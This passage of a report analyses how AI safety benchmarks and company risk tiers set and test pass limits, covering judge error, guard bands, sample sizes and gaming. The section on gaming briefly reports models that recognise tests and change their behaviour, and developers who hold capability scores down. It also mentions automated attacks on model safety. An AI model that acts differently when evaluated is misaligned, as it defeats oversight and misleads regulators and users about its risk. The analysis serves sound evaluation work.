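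Judge errors affect ratios more than order. Ghosh and colleagues designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, even if that meant many false alarms. Suppose the judges catch 95% of violations and wrongly flag 4% of acceptable answers. A system with a true violation rate of 4% would have a measured rate of 7.6%, and a reference with a true rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 13.1%. The true ratio of 0.4 corresponds to a grade of Very Good, but the measured ratio of 0.58 corresponds only to Good.

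Ghosh and colleagues point out that the reference rate has the same bias, and they think this greatly reduces the effect on grades. That is right for systems close to the reference, but for much safer systems the shared false alarms pull the ratio towards 1. False alarms could also make a grade of Excellent impossible, because with a 4% false alarm rate, even a system that never broke the rules would have a measured rate of 4%.

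### Deciding when the score is uncertain

Ghosh and colleagues warn that a system's range of uncertainty can cover more than one grade. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the metrology body JCGM, sets out a general method for deciding whether an item passes when its measurement is uncertain. It distinguishes the limit that the true value must meet from the acceptance limit, which the measured value must meet for the item to pass. A false acceptance passes an item whose true value breaks its limit, and a false rejection fails an item whose true value meets it.

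Suppose a regulator limits the violation rate to 15%, and a system's measured rate is 12% with an uncertainty of 2.8 points, the figure from the earlier uncertainty budget. If the tester passes every system with a measured rate below 15%, this one passes. But if the errors follow a normal distribution and the tester has no other information, there is about a 14% chance that its true rate is above the limit.

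A guard band makes false acceptance less likely. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the tester sets the acceptance limit 1.645 standard deviations, or 4.6 points, below the legal limit. A system then passes only if its measured value is 10.4% or less, and this one fails. The developer could retest with a more precise test, since halving the uncertainty would halve the guard band and raise the acceptance limit to 12.7%.

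The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. In JCGM's example, the police need strong evidence that a driver was speeding before they issue a fine. If a radar gun has an uncertainty of 2% and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, they should issue a fine only for readings above about 107 km/h. An AI regulator might ask a developer to prove that a system is below the limit before release, but require proof that it is above the limit before imposing a fine. A system measured at 12% would then fail the release test without giving grounds for a fine.

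A guard band of 4.6 points relies on differences between scores, so it needs at least an interval scale. With an ordinal score, the tester can instead require 95% confidence that the true score is below the limit. Applying any increasing function to both the scores and the limit preserves whether the score's 95th percentile is below the limit, so the verdict stays the same. The tester still needs a defensible estimate of how much the score varies.

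### What a limit of 0.1% requires

A limit as low as AILuminate's 0.1% requires a large test. Suppose a tester wants to show that a system's true violation rate is below 0.1%, and sees no violations at all. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of n independent prompts producing no violation would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 prompts without a violation therefore give a 95% upper bound of 0.1%. AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts per hazard, so a perfect result on one hazard gives an upper bound of about 0.3%, three times the limit for Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues' grading table allows a rate of exactly 0.1%, but their text requires less than 0.1%, so one violation in 1,000 prompts meets the limit in the table but not the one in the text.

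The full test has 12,000 prompts, so a system can have 12 violations and still be at the 0.1% limit. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit can allow only six. The table shows the chance of passing under each rule, assuming that results are independent across prompts and that the judges make no errors.

| True violation rate | Chance of passing with up to 12 violations | Chance of passing with up to 6 violations |
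|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 99% | 61% |
| 0.10% | 58% | 5% |
| 0.15% | 9% | 0.1% |

The stricter rule accepts almost no systems with a true rate of 0.15%, but it also fails 39% of systems whose true rate is half the limit. A shorter test makes this worse. With 3,000 prompts and no violations allowed, a system with a true rate of 0.05% would fail 78% of the time.

These calculations apply only to prompts like those in the test. Ten rewordings of each of 300 requests make 3,000 prompts, but if a system handles all ten rewordings of a request alike, the test contains only 300 independent results and the upper bound is about 1%. Ghosh and colleagues list small changes to the same prompts as one way a benchmark can look more comprehensive than it is.

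Attackers also choose their prompts. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used an automated tool to improve its attacks, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A bound of 0.1% on the rate of unsafe answers to fixed prompts doesn't rule out results like this. Ghosh and colleagues accept that an expert who adapted attacks to a particular system would find a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers.

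### One overall limit or a minimum for each domain

A limit on a composite index allows strengths to make up for dangerous weaknesses. AILuminate's overall grade has this problem because it pools answers from all twelve hazards. Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 prompts per hazard and breaks the rules on 40% of weapons prompts and 1% of prompts for every other hazard. It has 510 violations in 12,000 prompts, a rate of 4.25%. If the overall reference rate were 12%, the system would be Very Good overall, though only Fair on weapons. MLCommons also publishes the hazard grades, so a buyer can require at least Very Good on weapons regardless of the overall grade.

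Separate minimum requirements don't need a common scale. A buyer can require a violation rate below 1% in one domain, a rating of at least "adequate" in another and an independent audit in a third. Anyone can relabel a scale without changing the verdict if they relabel its limit too. This is consistent with the earlier result that indicators on separate ordinal scales can be combined into a ranking only by following one of them. The limits add information that the indicators lack, and they only sort systems into pass and fail, so two systems that pass everything remain unranked.

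The buyer now has to justify a limit for every domain. If "adequate" permits a catastrophe in one domain but only an inconvenience in another, the separate limits don't prevent the worst outcomes. They also don't cover risks that combine. A system might stay just within its limits for finding software weaknesses and for acting autonomously, yet be dangerous because it can do both.

More limits also mean more false rejections. If a system truly meets twelve limits but has an independent 5% chance of failing each test by bad luck, it will fail at least one test 46% of the time. The buyer can reduce this risk by using longer tests in each domain, which is better than averaging scores across domains because an average can hide a real weakness.

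### Safety levels in company frameworks

Several AI companies use tiers of capability or risk to decide which safeguards a model needs. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examines the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, as a way of measuring catastrophic risk. That policy defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories:

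- ASL-1 covered narrow systems such as chess programs.
- ASL-2 covered the general-purpose models of the time.
- ASL-3 covered models with certain dangerous capabilities.
- ASL-4 and higher levels covered greater dangers that Anthropic had yet to define in detail.

Kasirzadeh describes these levels as an ordinal representation of the underlying risk, so the steps between them need not be equal and adding levels together doesn't give a meaningful total. Kasirzadeh warns that several models, each below a catastrophic threshold, might exceed it together. The levels can't be used to calculate when that would happen.

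A model could reach ASL-3 either by substantially increasing the risk from weapons of mass destruction or by showing a low-level ability to replicate autonomously, so its level was in effect the highest of several ratings. As with NVIDIA's preliminary assessment, this ranks models correctly only if each level represents about the same risk in every domain.

The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. Kasirzadeh objects that Anthropic gave no rigorous justification for these figures, and that a developer could argue for a higher threshold to avoid stricter rules. The definition also implies an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. If 1,000 deaths and $100 billion of damage are equally bad, one death counts as much as $100 million of damage. Deaths and dollars are on ratio scales, but the policy's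 levels are not, because the policy assigned them from capability tests without estimating how many deaths a given result would lead to.

Kasirzadeh also criticises Anthropic's levels for having no upper bound. Biosafety levels stop at 4, but Anthropic could keep adding levels and postpone its strictest safeguards to ones it had not defined. This objection concerns the content of the tiers more than their scale type, because an ordinal scale can gain a new top level without changing the lower ones. But nobody can test whether a model has reached an undefined level.

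Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports replaced earlier commitments to pause in version 3.0, of February 2026, and that version 3.3 took effect in May. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, while Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels for each type of risk. A shared label such as High doesn't establish that a cybersecurity capability and a biological one are equally dangerous.

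The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, asks companies that sign its safety chapter to define tiers for each systemic risk. These tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. They are also ordinal, and because each company defines its own, one company's second tier may not match another's. The Code also asks for a safety margin. A company can provide one by acting on early signs of the next tier or by requiring high confidence that the model has not reached it, but not by subtracting from a tier number.

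Stelling and colleagues look for "if-then" pairs in company frameworks, which require safeguards to reach one threshold if a risk indicator reaches another. Each threshold needs only a scale that ranks levels. But the company must also show that the safeguards keep the remaining risk within a stated tolerance, and Stelling and colleagues want explicit risk modelling for this. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so two assessors could agree about everything a model did and still put it in different tiers.

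### Tiers with failure rates attached

Tiers can carry more information, as they do in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, in electrical, electronic and programmable systems.

| Level | Chance of a dangerous failure when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
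|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The level numbers are still only ordinal, so SIL 4 isn't "twice as safe" as SIL 2. But each level's boundaries are failure rates, and the highest rate a level permits is a tenth of what the level below it permits. Engineers can calculate with these rates. If two shutdown functions each fail one time in 100, and do so independently, they fail together one time in 10,000. No similar calculation is possible for two safeguards that an AI company has rated "strong".

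AILuminate's limit of 0.1% also can't be compared directly with a SIL, because the units differ. The limit is one failure in 1,000, which matches the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 for rarely used functions, but a popular chatbot receives harmful requests constantly, so the table's hourly rates are the relevant ones. At 10,000 harmful requests an hour, a violation rate of 0.1% means ten violating answers an hour, a million times the highest hourly rate in the table. That ratio doesn't measure how dangerous the chatbot is, because most violating answers don't cause an accident. To compare the two, an analyst would have to estimate how often a violating answer leads to serious harm.

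Engineers can estimate how often hardware components wear out at random, but a software fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies heavily on prescribed methods of design, testing and review, with stricter methods at higher levels. An AI developer could easily copy the standard's table of failure rates, but it would be much harder to produce evidence that a trained model stays within them.

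### Gaming near a limit

A fixed limit rewards developers for getting just past it, whether or not the risk falls. Mehta compares this with bank regulation, where banks reduced the capital they had to hold by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models. Regulators responded by barring banks from using their own models to reduce their risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables for AI, with developers publishing both their own figure and the standard one so that outsiders can see any gap.

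A developer can also get past a limit by testing repeatedly. A system with a true violation rate of 0.15% has a 9% chance of passing AILuminate's 0.1% limit on one set of 12,000 prompts. Trying ten independent sets and publishing the best result raises that chance to 62%. Allowing only six violations per set, instead of twelve, lowers the chance over ten sets to about 1%. A regulator can also require developers to register every attempt in advance and report them all.

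MLCommons keeps the official prompts and judges secret, discourages tuning a system to refuse the tested topics, and can ban developers who break its rules. It also offers a practice test with the same private judges, so developers can estimate their grade fairly well before taking the official test. The French results omit eligible systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, which either prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave their results out. If companies expecting poor grades are more likely to stay out, the published grades will make the industry look safer than it is. Because AILuminate doesn't test usefulness, a system could also get a top grade by refusing everything, though MLCommons thinks such systems are rare.

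AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, which could also get them past a limit. A guard band based only on sampling error doesn't protect against this.

When a high capability score triggers extra safeguards, developers have an incentive to score low, which they could do by testing a model without its best tools or giving it too little time. Mehta adds that companies might hide progress, or race past a threshold before stricter rules arrive. Mehta therefore prefers requirements that rise gradually and tighten when the whole industry is advancing quickly. Such requirements would be harder to time a release around than a fixed limit.

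Pass marks can also fail when risk is scored relative to other systems or companies. Mehta's proposed measure of the damage a misaligned model could do multiplies the model's training compute by its autonomy and reach, each rated relative to the most advanced system in the industry. If a new system doubled the maximum for both, an older model's score would fall to a quarter without the model becoming any safer. Mehta considers this suitable for monitoring a whole industry, but under a fixed limit it would let old models pass because newer ones were more dangerous. Stelling and colleagues found a similar problem in company frameworks, several of which measure risk relative to competitors. If every company's risk doubled, the ratios between companies would stay the same and none would fail.
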